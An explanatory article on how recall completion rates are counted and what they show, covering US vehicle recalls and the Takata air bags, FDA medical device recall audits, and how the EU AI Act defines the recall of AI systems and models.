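# Recall completion rates, over-the-air software recalls and the recall of AI systems

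## What a recall is and how its completion is counted

A recall is an action to repair, replace, disable or take back a product already in use because the product is unsafe or breaks a rule. Companies usually start recalls themselves, and a public regulator oversees them. The most familiar recalls are of cars, medicines, food and medical devices, but European Union law has also defined recall for artificial intelligence since 2024. The remedy is what the company offers to fix the problem, such as a repair, a replacement, a refund or a software change.

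Recalls seldom reach every unit. Cars change hands, letters go to old addresses, and some owners read the letter and do nothing. The usual measure of success is therefore the completion rate, the share of recalled units that the company has recorded as remedied. Newer technology could raise this rate. Manufacturers can send some products an over-the-air (OTA) software update by mobile network or Wi-Fi, with no workshop visit. An AI company may run its product entirely on its own servers, so that customers hold no units that need to be traced. Whether such products are easier to recall depends partly on what "complete" means, which differs between US vehicle law, US medical device law and the EU's AI Act.

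### Vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, oversees recalls of road vehicles. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer to act once it decides in good faith that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal safety standard. NHTSA can also make that decision itself, after hearing the manufacturer's side, and order a recall.

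The manufacturer first files a defect report with NHTSA, known as a Part 573 report after the regulation that governs it. The report identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and describes the plan for a free remedy. Within 60 days of filing, the manufacturer must write to the registered owners by first-class mail. If the remedy is not ready by then, owners get an interim letter, and a second one when it is. The manufacturer then reports its progress to NHTSA for eight consecutive quarters and once a year for the next three years, five years in all. Congress set this schedule by law in 2021. Before then, manufacturers had to file only six quarterly reports, as NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) shows. The text of the federal regulation on FindLaw, current to January 2025, still lists six, but NHTSA uses eight.

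The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code, it owes this remedy when the vehicle "is presented for remedy", so the owner has to bring the vehicle in. NHTSA acknowledges in *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) that it has no authority to make owners do so. The remedy also doesn't have to be free if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice. A vehicle recall is in effect an offer, and the completion rate mostly measures how many owners have accepted it.

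The quarterly reports contain running totals. The manufacturer gives the number of vehicles in the recall, the number it inspected and repaired, the number it inspected and found not to need repair, and the number it could not reach, split by reason: export, theft, scrapping, a letter that never arrived, or something else. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula that the agency applies to these totals:

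completion rate = 100 × (vehicles remedied) ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

The numerator of the completion rate includes vehicles that were inspected and needed no repair, and vehicles returned to inventory. The denominator excludes vehicles that nobody could reasonably expect to repair.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 10,000 cars, repairs 6,000, inspects and passes another 175, and reports 500 as exported, stolen or scrapped. The 500 are subtracted from the total, so the completion rate is 6,175 ÷ 9,500, or 65%. If the manufacturer had reported 1,500 cars as gone, the rate would be 6,175 ÷ 8,500, or about 73%, with no additional repairs. This is a weakness because NHTSA cannot independently verify the repairs or the deductions. State rules on scrapping and vehicle titles differ, and NHTSA acknowledges that some vehicles are wrongly labeled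 "unreachable" as a result. A car whose owner never received the recall letter may also be labeled this way, even though someone may still be driving it.

NHTSA also gets only one total per recall, with no breakdown by model year. If a recall covers 100,000 cars from two model years, the agency can't tell whether 99,000 of them are from the older year or only 1,000. It therefore sorts recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle in them, which is a rough substitute for the age of the cars people brought in.

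When NHTSA averages completion rates over several recalls, it weights each recall by its number of vehicles. It explains why with two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020. One covered roughly 700 vehicles and reached 100% completion, and the other covered roughly 3,000 and reached 86%. The plain average is 93%, while the weighted average is (700 × 100% + 3,000 × 86%) ÷ 3,700, or 89%.

The gap is small here, but recalls vary widely in size. Of the 3,297 light-vehicle recalls from 2010 to 2022 that NHTSA analysed, more than a quarter covered fewer than 600 vehicles each, a quarter covered more than 59,000, and the largest covered over five million. The weighted figure is the better guide to how many unrepaired cars are on the road, but a few very large recalls dominate it, so it does not show well how a typical recall goes.

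A completion rate also depends on when it is measured. Some manufacturers keep reporting long after the law lets them stop, so their latest figures cover a longer period of repairs than other manufacturers' do. To make recalls comparable, NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report to Congress*, the second of three such reports, uses the rate in the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available (the fifth-quarter rate). It leaves out recalls that have not reached a fifth report, and uses the earlier report for any recall that reached 100% sooner. Manufacturers had to file only six quarterly reports at the time, so the fifth was close to the last that NHTSA could expect from all of them.

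The fifth-quarter rate is counted from the start of the remedy, so it leaves out any wait between the defect report and the remedy. In the slowest recall in NHTSA's data, that wait was 911 days, so the fifth-quarter rate measures completion about three and a half years after the manufacturer reported the defect.

The 2021 law also requires NHTSA to publish a yearly list of completion rates for recalls that have eight quarterly reports. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives each rate as of the eighth quarter. Owners have had three more quarters to respond by then than by the fifth quarter, so an eighth-quarter rate that is higher than a fifth-quarter rate is not in itself evidence of progress. Completion can keep rising after the eighth quarter, because vehicle recalls never expire and owners can still claim the repair. In its notes to the list, NHTSA warns against comparing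 recalls or manufacturers at all, because parts shortages delay some remedies and not others.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical device recalls in the United States, uses different terms. A device recall is either a correction or a removal. *Definitions*, from the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, describes a correction as repairing, adjusting, relabeling, inspecting or destroying a device without moving it from where it is used. *Corrections and Removals*, from the trade publication MD+DI, describes a removal as physically moving the device elsewhere for the same kind of work.

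The difference between a correction and a removal is therefore where the work is done. Updating an insulin pump's software is a correction if the patient keeps the pump at home, and a removal if the pump goes back to the factory. Inspection also counts as a correction and includes monitoring the patient, so a company can correct a faulty implant while it stays in the body. According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, manufacturers must report a correction or removal only when its purpose is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk.

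*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting a reportable recall. It draws up a strategy that covers whom it will notify and how, then contacts hospitals, doctors or patients. FDA staff review the strategy and may recommend changes, but they cannot require them if the manufacturer started the recall. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times since 1990 and not at all since 1992.

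NHTSA does not grade vehicle recalls by danger. The FDA grades every device recall:

- Class I, the most serious, is for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. GAO's example is a heart pump whose catheter was piercing the wall of the left ventricle.
- Class II is for devices that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where serious harm is a remote possibility, such as replacement joints in defective packaging that exposed them to oxidation.
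- Class III is for devices unlikely to cause harm, such as breathing equipment with the wrong expiry date on the packet.

The FDA also sorts the devices themselves into three classes, but in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest. A class III device can be the subject of a class I recall.

The FDA's records use two easily confused words for the end of a recall. One is "completed", which means the manufacturer judges that it has taken back all the products it could reasonably expect to recover, or has finished all its corrections. The manufacturer then asks the FDA to close the case, and FDA staff change its status from "ongoing" to "completed" on the manufacturer's word.

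The FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device, in line with the recall strategy, and has properly dealt with the recalled products. For class I recalls, the FDA's device centre must also agree. The agency's policy is to terminate within three months of completion, and the audits cover how well it follows this policy. A device corrected under the recall stays in use after termination.

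Both words leave room for missing devices, because both depend on what is reasonable. GAO's *Medical Devices*, the web page for an earlier audit of the same process, reports that the FDA has set thresholds for the proportion of devices it expects a company to correct or remove before a recall is terminated, and that these vary by class of recall. The agency also considers how long the device had been on sale before the recall and whether it was a consumable, since a used and discarded catheter can't be returned. A terminated device recall is still not equivalent to a car recall at 100%, because the FDA is judging the company's effort, whereas NHTSA's figure is a proportion of vehicles based on the manufacturers' own counts.

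### AI systems and models

The EU's AI Act treats AI much as older European laws treat machinery or toys, as a product that a company must make safe before selling and may have to take back afterwards. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Under *Article 3*, a recall is any measure meant to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The 2026 amending regulation added definitions for small and mid-sized companies but did not change the wording on recall and withdrawal.

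Two things about this definition are odd for a reader used to car recalls. First, it does not include repair. In the United States, a software update that fixes a safety defect in a car is a recall, but the Act treats the same kind of fix by an AI provider as a corrective action and uses "recall" for taking the system out of use. Second, the definition depends on a measure's aim, so a measure that reaches only one deployer in ten is still a recall.

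Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request that the provider comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk, and it may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not separately define the recall of a model. Article 3 defines recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 93 concerns the models inside them.

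How fully a provider can recall an AI model depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can switch it off or swap in an earlier version without touching any customer's machine. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The provider can take down its own download page, which resembles a withdrawal, but this does not affect the copies that other people already have.

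The Act does not require anybody to report a completion rate. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system (one for hiring or credit scoring, for instance) to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules, and to inform the deployers. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also tell the authorities what corrective action it has taken. Article 73 covers reports of serious incidents. Article 79 comes closest to setting a standard of completeness, because a company ordered to act by a national authority must do so for all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. On paper this requires 100% completion, but the Act has no formula for checking it and no schedule of progress reports like the one carmakers follow. A regulator that wanted a rate would also have to decide what to count, which is less obvious than with cars. One hosted model may serve a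 few thousand business customers and, through their products, many millions of people, and the share of customers cut off may differ from the share of people.

### Whether the remedy works

A completion rate shows how many units have had the remedy. It does not measure remedy effectiveness, meaning whether the remedy removes the hazard. NHTSA's formula counts a car with an ineffective repair the same as a car with an effective one.

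Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the price. Failure to repair it adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in is presumptive evidence that the time was unreasonable. This rule protects the individual owner but does not affect the completion rate. NHTSA also watches for bad repairs through its list of high-risk recalls, which includes "re-recalls", where a manufacturer has to recall vehicles again, and any recall with an over-the-air remedy.

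The FDA's term "effectiveness checks" is misleading in device recalls. GAO describes the purpose of these checks as verifying that customers received the recall notice and are taking appropriate action, so a recall could pass them even if the correction does not work. Manufacturers do not have to perform the checks for every recall.

The distinction matters for software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an over-the-air update reaches 99% of the recalled cars but removes the hazard in only 40% of the cars that get it. The hazard is then gone from about 40% of the fleet (0.99 × 0.40). A workshop repair that reaches 65% of the cars and works in 95% of those removes it from about 62%. The update has a much higher completion rate but leaves more cars with the hazard. To estimate shares of accidents from these figures, one would also have to assume that the cars that miss the repair are driven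 as much, and as carefully, as the rest, which completion data cannot confirm.

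## Regulators' counts: how many recalled cars are repaired

In the US, major manufacturers had repaired 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter of a recall, according to a January 2025 NHTSA study. The study covered 3,297 recalls of cars, SUVs, minivans and pickups that began between 2010 and 2022. These recalls involved 336 million vehicles, counting a vehicle again each time it was recalled. The lowest annual rate was 52%, in 2015, and the highest was 69%, in 2022. If the 61% rate held for all 336 million, about 130 million repairs were still outstanding at that point, minus those for vehicles no longer on the road or in the country.

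### Age, delay and manufacturer

NHTSA tried 13 features of a recall as predictors of its completion rate, including the part involved, the number of vehicles, and whether the description mentioned a crash, a fire or a death. The three best predictors were the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the time between the defect report and the remedy, and the manufacturer.

Age has the strongest influence. These are NHTSA's fifth-quarter rates, weighted by number of vehicles:

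| Age of oldest vehicle | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 88.9% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 65.7% | 66.0% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 40.4% | 45.7% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% | 34.2% |

The 34.2% in the bottom row probably overstates the repair rate for ten-year-old cars. About 55% of the recalls cover more than one model year, so the figure includes some newer cars, which owners repair more often.

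The table also shows why the yearly totals are hard to interpret. The overall rate was highest in 2022, but the newest and oldest cars both had lower rates that year than in 2018, and the middle group gained only half a point. The overall rate probably rose because newer cars made up more of the 2022 total, which raises the average even if no group of owners becomes more responsive.

Age matters because manufacturers gradually lose touch with a car's owner. A new car goes back to a franchised dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer has the buyer's phone number and a reason to keep the customer. Once the warranty ends and the owner switches to an independent garage or sells the car, the manufacturer depends on state registration records, which it usually buys through data brokers. According to NHTSA's April 2026 report to Congress, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles in older recalls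 change owner or address each year. At that upper rate, if the changes were spread evenly, an address list that nobody updated would be right for only about a third of the cars after three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting its letters. In a pilot that sent people to knock on doors, nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

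Delays in providing a remedy are also associated with lower completion rates. NHTSA finds that completion is roughly 67% when the manufacturer tells owners of an available remedy within 60 days of the defect report, and roughly 45% when the remedy takes a year or more. The 22-point gap is not purely the effect of waiting, because some of the slowest recalls also involved old cars. NHTSA suspects that owners lose interest when they call a dealer and hear that there are no parts, but it has no data on how many do.

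Differences between manufacturers are the hardest to interpret. From 2018 to 2022, Subaru's completion rate averaged more than 80% and BMW's 49.0%, compared with 62.1% for the major manufacturers together. Mercedes-Benz's rate rose from 24.5% for its 2019 recalls to 90.3% for its 2020 recalls. A company is unlikely to get that much better at reaching its customers in a year, so the cars and defects probably changed. NHTSA declines to conclude that any manufacturer performed better than another, and notes that the differences might disappear in another period.

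NHTSA used the three features to build a model that predicts a recall's completion rate. It compared several statistical methods by fitting each to four-fifths of the recalls and testing it on the remaining fifth, five times over, and chose the most accurate. The model's prediction was within 10 percentage points of the true rate for 61% of all recalls and 65% of those by major manufacturers. NHTSA measured this accuracy on the same set of recalls it used to build the model, so new recalls may be harder to predict. The model is still useful for finding recalls that underperform. Of the 2,515 recalls in which the oldest vehicle was four years old or less, 552 had completion rates below 75%, and vehicle age is a poor explanation for their low rates.

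### What the regulator cannot see

The model's errors suggest that factors NHTSA doesn't measure also affect repair rates. The agency has no data on owners, such as their income or where they live, or on what each repair would have cost, though people may be more willing to get a free repair that looks expensive. It also gets no breakdown by vehicle model, so it can't compare a Ford Transit van needed for work with a Mustang driven at weekends.

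NHTSA also has no measure of severity. It tried to approximate one by searching recall descriptions for words such as "crash" and "fire", but a recall for a wrong tyre-pressure label can also mention a crash, because an overinflated tyre might burst. The final model included none of these words. This is only weak evidence that owners ignore danger, because the words are a poor guide to how dangerous a defect is and owners may never have read them.

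These figures come from manufacturers' own counts. After the Transportation Department's Inspector General criticised NHTSA's oversight of recalls, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that the public has no other way to know how many defective vehicles are on the road. It also said that NHTSA too often ignores owners who report that a recall repair did not fix the problem. Such reports could show whether remedies work.

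### Why owners don't come in

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) examines what affects whether owners get recalled cars repaired. It draws on a review of ten years of literature and interviews with NHTSA officials and 27 organisations, including eight carmakers. The five factors that came up most were convenience, how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is, whether the owner knows about the recall, whether parts are available, and the age of the vehicle. GAO doesn't estimate how much each factor affects repair rates. Some interviewees said the COVID-19 pandemic had made parts scarcer and waits longer, which may partly explain why completion rates for the newest cars fell after 2019.

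Convenience probably affects whether owners get recalled cars repaired. NHTSA reports that in a 2018 survey by the independent monitor of the Takata air bag recalls, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. The figure was about the same in a later survey by the consultancy Stout. Only half of the monitor's respondents would travel up to 10 miles for a repair. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls with over-the-air remedies have very high completion rates because owners have so little to do.

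Many owners also misunderstand the letters that do arrive. The Takata monitor interviewed people whose air bags could explode and found that many thought the bag might fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would protect them. Others took the letter for a scam. NHTSA's *Tips for Increasing Recall Completion Rates* advises manufacturers to leave out reassurances such as "no injuries have occurred to date".

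Some of the reported gains from manufacturers' and states' efforts to reach owners are very large. In 2019 several state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own logo to about 4.6 million owners of cars with Takata air bags, and NHTSA reports that repair rates in some states rose by more than 300%. Emails to about 37,000 toll-road customers in Virginia produced completion rates eight to ten times those of other outreach. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates, because a repair rate that quadruples from 1% of cars a month reaches only 4%.

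With grants from NHTSA, California, Maryland, Ohio and Texas told owners about 9.5 million open recalls, mostly when the owners renewed their registration. Owners had nearly 2 million of those recalls repaired while the programmes ran, or about one in five, though some of these owners would have gone to the dealer anyway.

*Digital marketing improves product recall compliance* (2021) estimates that NHTSA's "Safe Cars Save Lives" advertising campaign led to 20,712 more repaired vehicles per recall in its first four quarters than there would have been without it. That figure is for recalls unrelated to air bags, and the gain for air bag inflators was larger. NHTSA says the field still lacks a body of peer-reviewed research on which messages get owners to act. GAO recommended in 2024 that the agency plan regular research into why owners do or don't get repairs, and still listed the recommendation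 as open in January 2026.

### The Takata air bags

The Takata recalls, which involve 19 manufacturers, are the largest in US history. They were hampered by old cars, missing parts and owners nobody could find, all of which lower completion rates. Takata was a Japanese supplier whose inflators burned a chemical propellant to fill the air bag in a crash. Years of heat and humidity break down the propellant until it burns too fast, and the metal inflator can then burst and throw shrapnel at the people in the car. NHTSA counts about 67 million recalled air bags in the United States, 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 alleged injuries.

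At first manufacturers had far too few replacement parts. By October 2015 they had fixed 22.5% of the 23.4 million air bags then under recall, according to the Cars.com article *Takata Recall Update*. The next month NHTSA set up its first coordinated remedy programme. It sorted vehicles into priority groups, eventually 12, by age and exposure to heat and humidity, and set a date by which manufacturers had to have enough parts for each group. The dates ran from March 2016 for the most dangerous cars to September 2020 for the least dangerous. Some manufacturers installed new copies of the same Takata inflator as a stopgap, because a new one is less likely to explode than an old one, but those cars need a second repair.

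Repairs were slow at first and then sped up. Insurance Journal (2017) reported from the monitor's figures that about 20 million vehicles, 64% of those affected at the time, still had defective inflators in September 2017. NHTSA reported that the number of unrepaired vehicles in the three most urgent groups fell by half during 2018. By January 2024 GAO put completion at almost 80%, after manufacturers had contacted owners at least monthly, offered loan cars and sent mechanics to people's homes.

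Fifth-quarter rates cover only the early Takata repairs. For recalls from 2010 to 2022, Mercedes-Benz had remedied 12.2% of its Takata vehicles by the fifth quarter, against 70.2% in its other recalls. Every major manufacturer with Takata recalls except Land Rover had a lower rate for them than for its other recalls, although the gap at Honda was much smaller. The monitor of the Takata recalls wrote, in a report that NHTSA published, that their completion had "far outpaced" that of other recalls of older vehicles. Both findings can be true because the monitor compared only older vehicles, while the manufacturers' other recalls include many new ones.

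Car Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* reports that CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, found more than 4.8 million vehicles still on the road with unreplaced inflators twelve years after the 2014 recall, down from 6 million two years earlier. This latest figure counts vehicles, each of which can have two bad inflators. NHTSA publishes its own figures for air bags remaining, but since 2022 it has let manufacturers apply to reclassify some of the unrepaired ones, including those in cars whose owners have refused the repair or never responded. A dangerous air bag can therefore drop out of the remaining total while it is still in the car.

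Deaths have continued despite high completion rates. In 2022 a driver died in a Ford pickup after the company had sent more than a hundred notices to the owner's home, sent text messages, and had someone visit to try to book the repair. Ford put its completion rate at 97% (Claims Journal, 2022). Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord that later crashed fatally in Kentucky (Insurance Journal, 2022). The owner had bought the car in 2008, three years before the recall. The death count also lags. NHTSA confirmed the 28th death, from a 2018 crash in Alabama, only in September 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

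In February 2026 FCA, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026). By then dealers had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators in FCA vehicles. With one or two defective inflators in each remaining car, that was roughly 94% to 97% of the total, excluding cars FCA had written off.

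The Takata recalls are also still growing. *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*, in The Business Times, reported that the two companies recalled about 1.1 million more US vehicles on November 20, 2026; the 1.6 million is the worldwide figure. The inflators contain a drying agent, which those recalled earlier lacked, and no one has reported a rupture in these vehicles. The companies recalled the vehicles because of early signs that the propellant was degrading. The oldest Toyotas date from 2002, and Toyota expects replacement parts by early 2027. At the average rates for 2018 to 2022, about a third of cars this old are repaired by the fifth quarter of a recall.

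Some countries got more recalled cars repaired by making the repair a condition of using the car. Australia temporarily refused registration to cars with unrepaired Takata air bags and reached 99.9% completion, according to NHTSA. Germany withdraws a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall. On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, who runs the compensation fund for Takata victims, asked 56 US states and territories to require the repair for registration renewals, inspections and changes of ownership (EconoTimes, *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*, 2026). NHTSA objects that such rules would fall hardest on poorer households, which own more of the old cars and may have no other way to get around. That hardship is real, but the same households are also driving with the unrepaired air bags.

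### Newer figures

NHTSA's April 2026 report gives an average of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, higher than the 2025 study's 61%. This doesn't mean that completion improved, because the NHTSA figure covers vehicle recalls in general, the 2025 figure covers only major light-vehicle manufacturers, and the years differ.

NHTSA's 2025 completion tables cover every kind of vehicle, and their eighth-quarter rates run from 0% to 100%. BMW averaged 49.0% for 2018 to 2022, but 21 of its 26 recalls in the 2025 tables were above 90%, and none covered more than 19,000 vehicles. Three extra quarters of repairs account for some of the difference, but a set of small recalls is also a very different task from replacing air bags in hundreds of thousands of ageing cars. The Aluminum Trailer Company had a completion rate of 21% in its largest recall, which covered 757 trailers.

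The most recent figure comes from Recall Masters, which sells recall services to the car trade. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds* describes the company's calculation, from NHTSA data, that by February 2026 manufacturers had repaired 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025. The company called first-year completion a record and said that many 2025 recalls had passed 90%. Both figures can be true if the recalls above 90% were mostly small. The 50.3% is not comparable with a fifth-quarter rate, because cars recalled in January 2025 had a year to be repaired and those recalled in December had only weeks. Some months before the new Honda and Toyota recalls, Recall Masters also suggested that the industry might finally be moving past the Takata problem.

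### Whether repairs prevent crashes

Completion rates would matter less if the repairs did little for safety, and for decades nobody had measured whether they did. The Cato Institute's 2009 article *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* criticised NHTSA for refusing to study the question. It argued that every recall sends people on extra trips to a dealer, that the extra driving causes some crashes, and that the recall programme could therefore do harm if most defects were minor.

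The main peer-reviewed study, *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (Bae and Benítez-Silva, 2011), combined surveys of individual drivers' accidents with recall data for each vehicle model. The surveys covered different drivers each year, so the two economists grouped drivers by model and followed the groups over time, a method known as a synthetic panel. They estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced that model's accidents by between 0.78% and 1.6%. An effect of this size is plausible, since most crashes have nothing to do with a defect. Models whose recalls had higher repair rates also had fewer accidents in the following years. But group averages cannot show whether the repaired cars were the ones that had fewer accidents, and owners who respond to recalls may also be more careful drivers.

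Insurance claims give a second estimate, for fires only. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that vehicles with fire-related defects had a rate of non-crash fire claims 23% higher than other vehicles before the recall and 12% higher afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014). The excess risk was therefore about half as large after the recall. The absolute change is small because such fires are rare, at 2.6 claims per 10,000 insured vehicles a year.

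The institute suggested that the remaining excess came from owners who had not followed up on the notice. If so, and if each repair removed the whole excess, about half the cars had been repaired, which is close to NHTSA's averages. But the same result would appear if dealers had repaired nearly all the cars and the repair worked only half the time. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare claims for repaired cars with claims for unrepaired cars of the same model and age. Manufacturers have records of which cars were repaired, but they send NHTSA only the totals.

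## Audits of medical device recalls

The FDA collects data on the completion of medical device recalls but, unlike NHTSA for cars, publishes no completion rates. Its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) requires staff to enter the quantity recovered or the number of units corrected before terminating a class I recall, the most dangerous kind. Because these figures aren't published, the best evidence on how many devices companies reach comes from a 2011 GAO report, for which auditors read the FDA's files on 53 class I recalls. GAO's second audit, in December 2025, covers far more recalls, but it measures how quickly the FDA closes them and doesn't count the devices corrected.

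### What the case files contained

Companies started 3,510 device recalls from 2005 through 2009, and the FDA classified 131 of them as class I. GAO chose the four FDA district offices with the most files available and read every class I file they could supply, which covered 53 recalls. These were 40% of the class I recalls from those years but not a random sample.

By early 2011, 13 of the 53 recalls were still running, and the FDA had accepted the other 40 as completed or terminated. The company had corrected or removed every device in 19 of those 40 recalls, but not in the other 21.

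GAO lists these 21 recalls one by one, and for 16 of them it gives both the number of units recalled and the number corrected or removed. These are nine of the 16:

| Device | Units recalled | Corrected or removed | Share | Reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating pad | 408,599 | 119 | 0.03% | Company assumed most had been thrown away |
| Balloon pump for the aorta, with control system | 13,570 | 1,174 | 9% | Some users did not respond, other units already used |
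| Insulin syringe | 471,000 | 61,351 | 13% | Probably used or thrown away |
| Carotid stent system | 1,570 | 619 | 39% | Used or disposed of |
| Endoscopic injector | 9,984 | 4,114 | 41% | Users could not find many, others already used |
| Implantable drug pump | 1,742 | 1,497 | 86% | Some still implanted or of unknown status |
| Pacemaker | 23,987 | 22,255 | 93% | No implant record for the rest |
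| Implantable defibrillator | 14,010 | 13,839 | 99% | No implant record for the rest |
| Ventilator | 277 | 276 | 99.6% | One missing from a nursing home |

Companies corrected or removed about 12% of the recalled units across all 16 recalls, but this average is not very informative because the syringe and heating pad recalls account for 92% of all units. Without those two recalls, the share is 67%.

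Completion rates depend mostly on the type of device. Hospitals keep records of who has a pacemaker, and the company can use them to find patients. Recalls of pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and implanted pumps reached between 86% and 99% of units where GAO has full figures. A correction can consist of monitoring the patient, so surgeons did not necessarily replace these devices. Nobody keeps such records for syringes. In one recall of breathing tubes packed in children's medical kits, the company got back 200 of the 1,400 tubes it had distributed and said that doctors had probably used the rest.

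A low share can therefore mean either that the hazard is still in people's homes or that the product no longer exists. The company recalled the heating pads, which could cause burns and fires, six years after making them and assumed that owners had disposed of most of them. NHTSA's formula for cars subtracts scrapped vehicles from the total. If the pad maker had done the same with all 408,480 missing pads, it could have reported a rate of 100% with 119 returns. States keep titles and registrations for cars, which give some support to a carmaker's deductions, but a heating pad maker can only guess how many pads have been thrown away.

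Some users did not return recalled devices. People who had bought a magnetic device for back pain and arthritis, which the FDA had never cleared, refused to return it despite the agency's warnings. One company recovered only 27 of 539 surgical probes that it had wrongly labeled as sterile, because many users had sterilized the probes themselves and then used them.

Hospitals also lose track of equipment. Several told GAO that they had no inventory system to track devices through the building, so staff had to search by hand, sometimes at more than one site. To address this, the FDA published a rule in 2013 establishing the unique device identifier, a code on the label that hospitals can scan. Manufacturers now print the codes, but MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that hospitals and insurers have been slower to use them, and quotes an interviewee who has seen devices "get implanted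 after a recall happens".

### How the FDA checks a company's work

Companies and the FDA each run checks meant to catch recalls that go badly. Companies carry out effectiveness checks on their own recalls. At the time of GAO's first audit, the FDA recommended that companies check every affected customer and user in a class I recall, 10% in a class II recall and 2% in a class III recall. FDA investigators carry out audit checks by visiting or telephoning a sample of customers.

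GAO read 2,196 audit check forms from 45 of the 53 recalls and found inconsistencies in nearly 90% of those recalls. One recall was for an implanted pump whose connection to its catheter could fail and give the patient the wrong dose. Investigators contacted 68 doctors, and 14 had not received the notice or did not remember it. They judged the recall ineffective in eight of these cases and effective in the other six, although a doctor who never saw the instructions could not have followed them. In some of the six, the company had proved that it sent the notice. In others, the doctor had no pumps in stock, but patients could already have had one implanted.

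Investigators also made few audit checks, with an average of 51 per recall and a minimum of two. In 17 of the 45 recalls, they made fewer than the FDA had assigned. In 21 of the 40 finished recalls, GAO found no evidence that the FDA had done anything beyond audit checks to verify that the recall was complete.

Long gaps between a company's request to close a recall and the FDA's review added to the risk. One maker of portable defibrillators asked the FDA to terminate its recall in February 2006. The FDA did not begin its assessment until May 2010, because staff had left and their successors didn't know that the case was open. It learned only then that 91 users had never confirmed a required upgrade and that the company could not locate another 13 devices.

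A second case shows why counting units is not enough to judge a recall. In December 2005 a company recalled a system of screws and rods for the spine because its screws were coming loose after surgery. It removed every device, so a completion rate would have been 100%. It then changed the design and put the system back on sale in April 2006. When the FDA inspected the factory in September 2007, it found that the change had not fixed the problem. By then the agency had received five reports of patients who needed further surgery after the relaunch. A second recall began in May 2009.

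### What changed after 2011

In 2011 the FDA had no benchmark for the share of devices that a company should recover. Manufacturers' representatives told GAO that the FDA was generally satisfied with three attempts to contact each customer. GAO recommended explicit criteria, and Congress required them by law in 2012. The U.S. Code's *Program to improve the device recall system* now requires the FDA to develop "detailed criteria" for judging whether a company has performed an effective correction, and to document its reasons for terminating each recall.

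The FDA responded with its thresholds for the share of devices corrected and a standard form on which staff record why they consider a recall finished. These are improvements on the files that GAO read, in which it found little explanation for any termination. Schmitt reported in *CDRH Terminating High-Risk Device Recalls Faster As Class I’s Increase In 2012* that officials at two manufacturers, Philips Medical Systems and Cordis, thought the FDA now wanted nearly 100% of the product off the market before it would close a recall.

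It is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the thresholds are, because GAO's account of them contains no percentages and the FDA does not appear to have published the thresholds or a tally of how recalls have performed against them. Outsiders can see that the FDA terminated a recall, but not what share of the devices the company had reached.

The FDA's published advice to companies shows what it accepts as evidence. In the presentation *Office of Medical Devices and Radiological Health Recalls*, Andress (2020), an FDA recall coordinator, recommended that companies try to contact customers at least three times, using different methods. The company has to account for any difference between the number of devices in its first and last reports. She also said that the FDA does not treat a delivery receipt as a customer's response. FDA's *Medical Device Recalls and Reports of Corrections and Removals*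 applies the same rule to email read receipts, which prove only that somebody opened the message.

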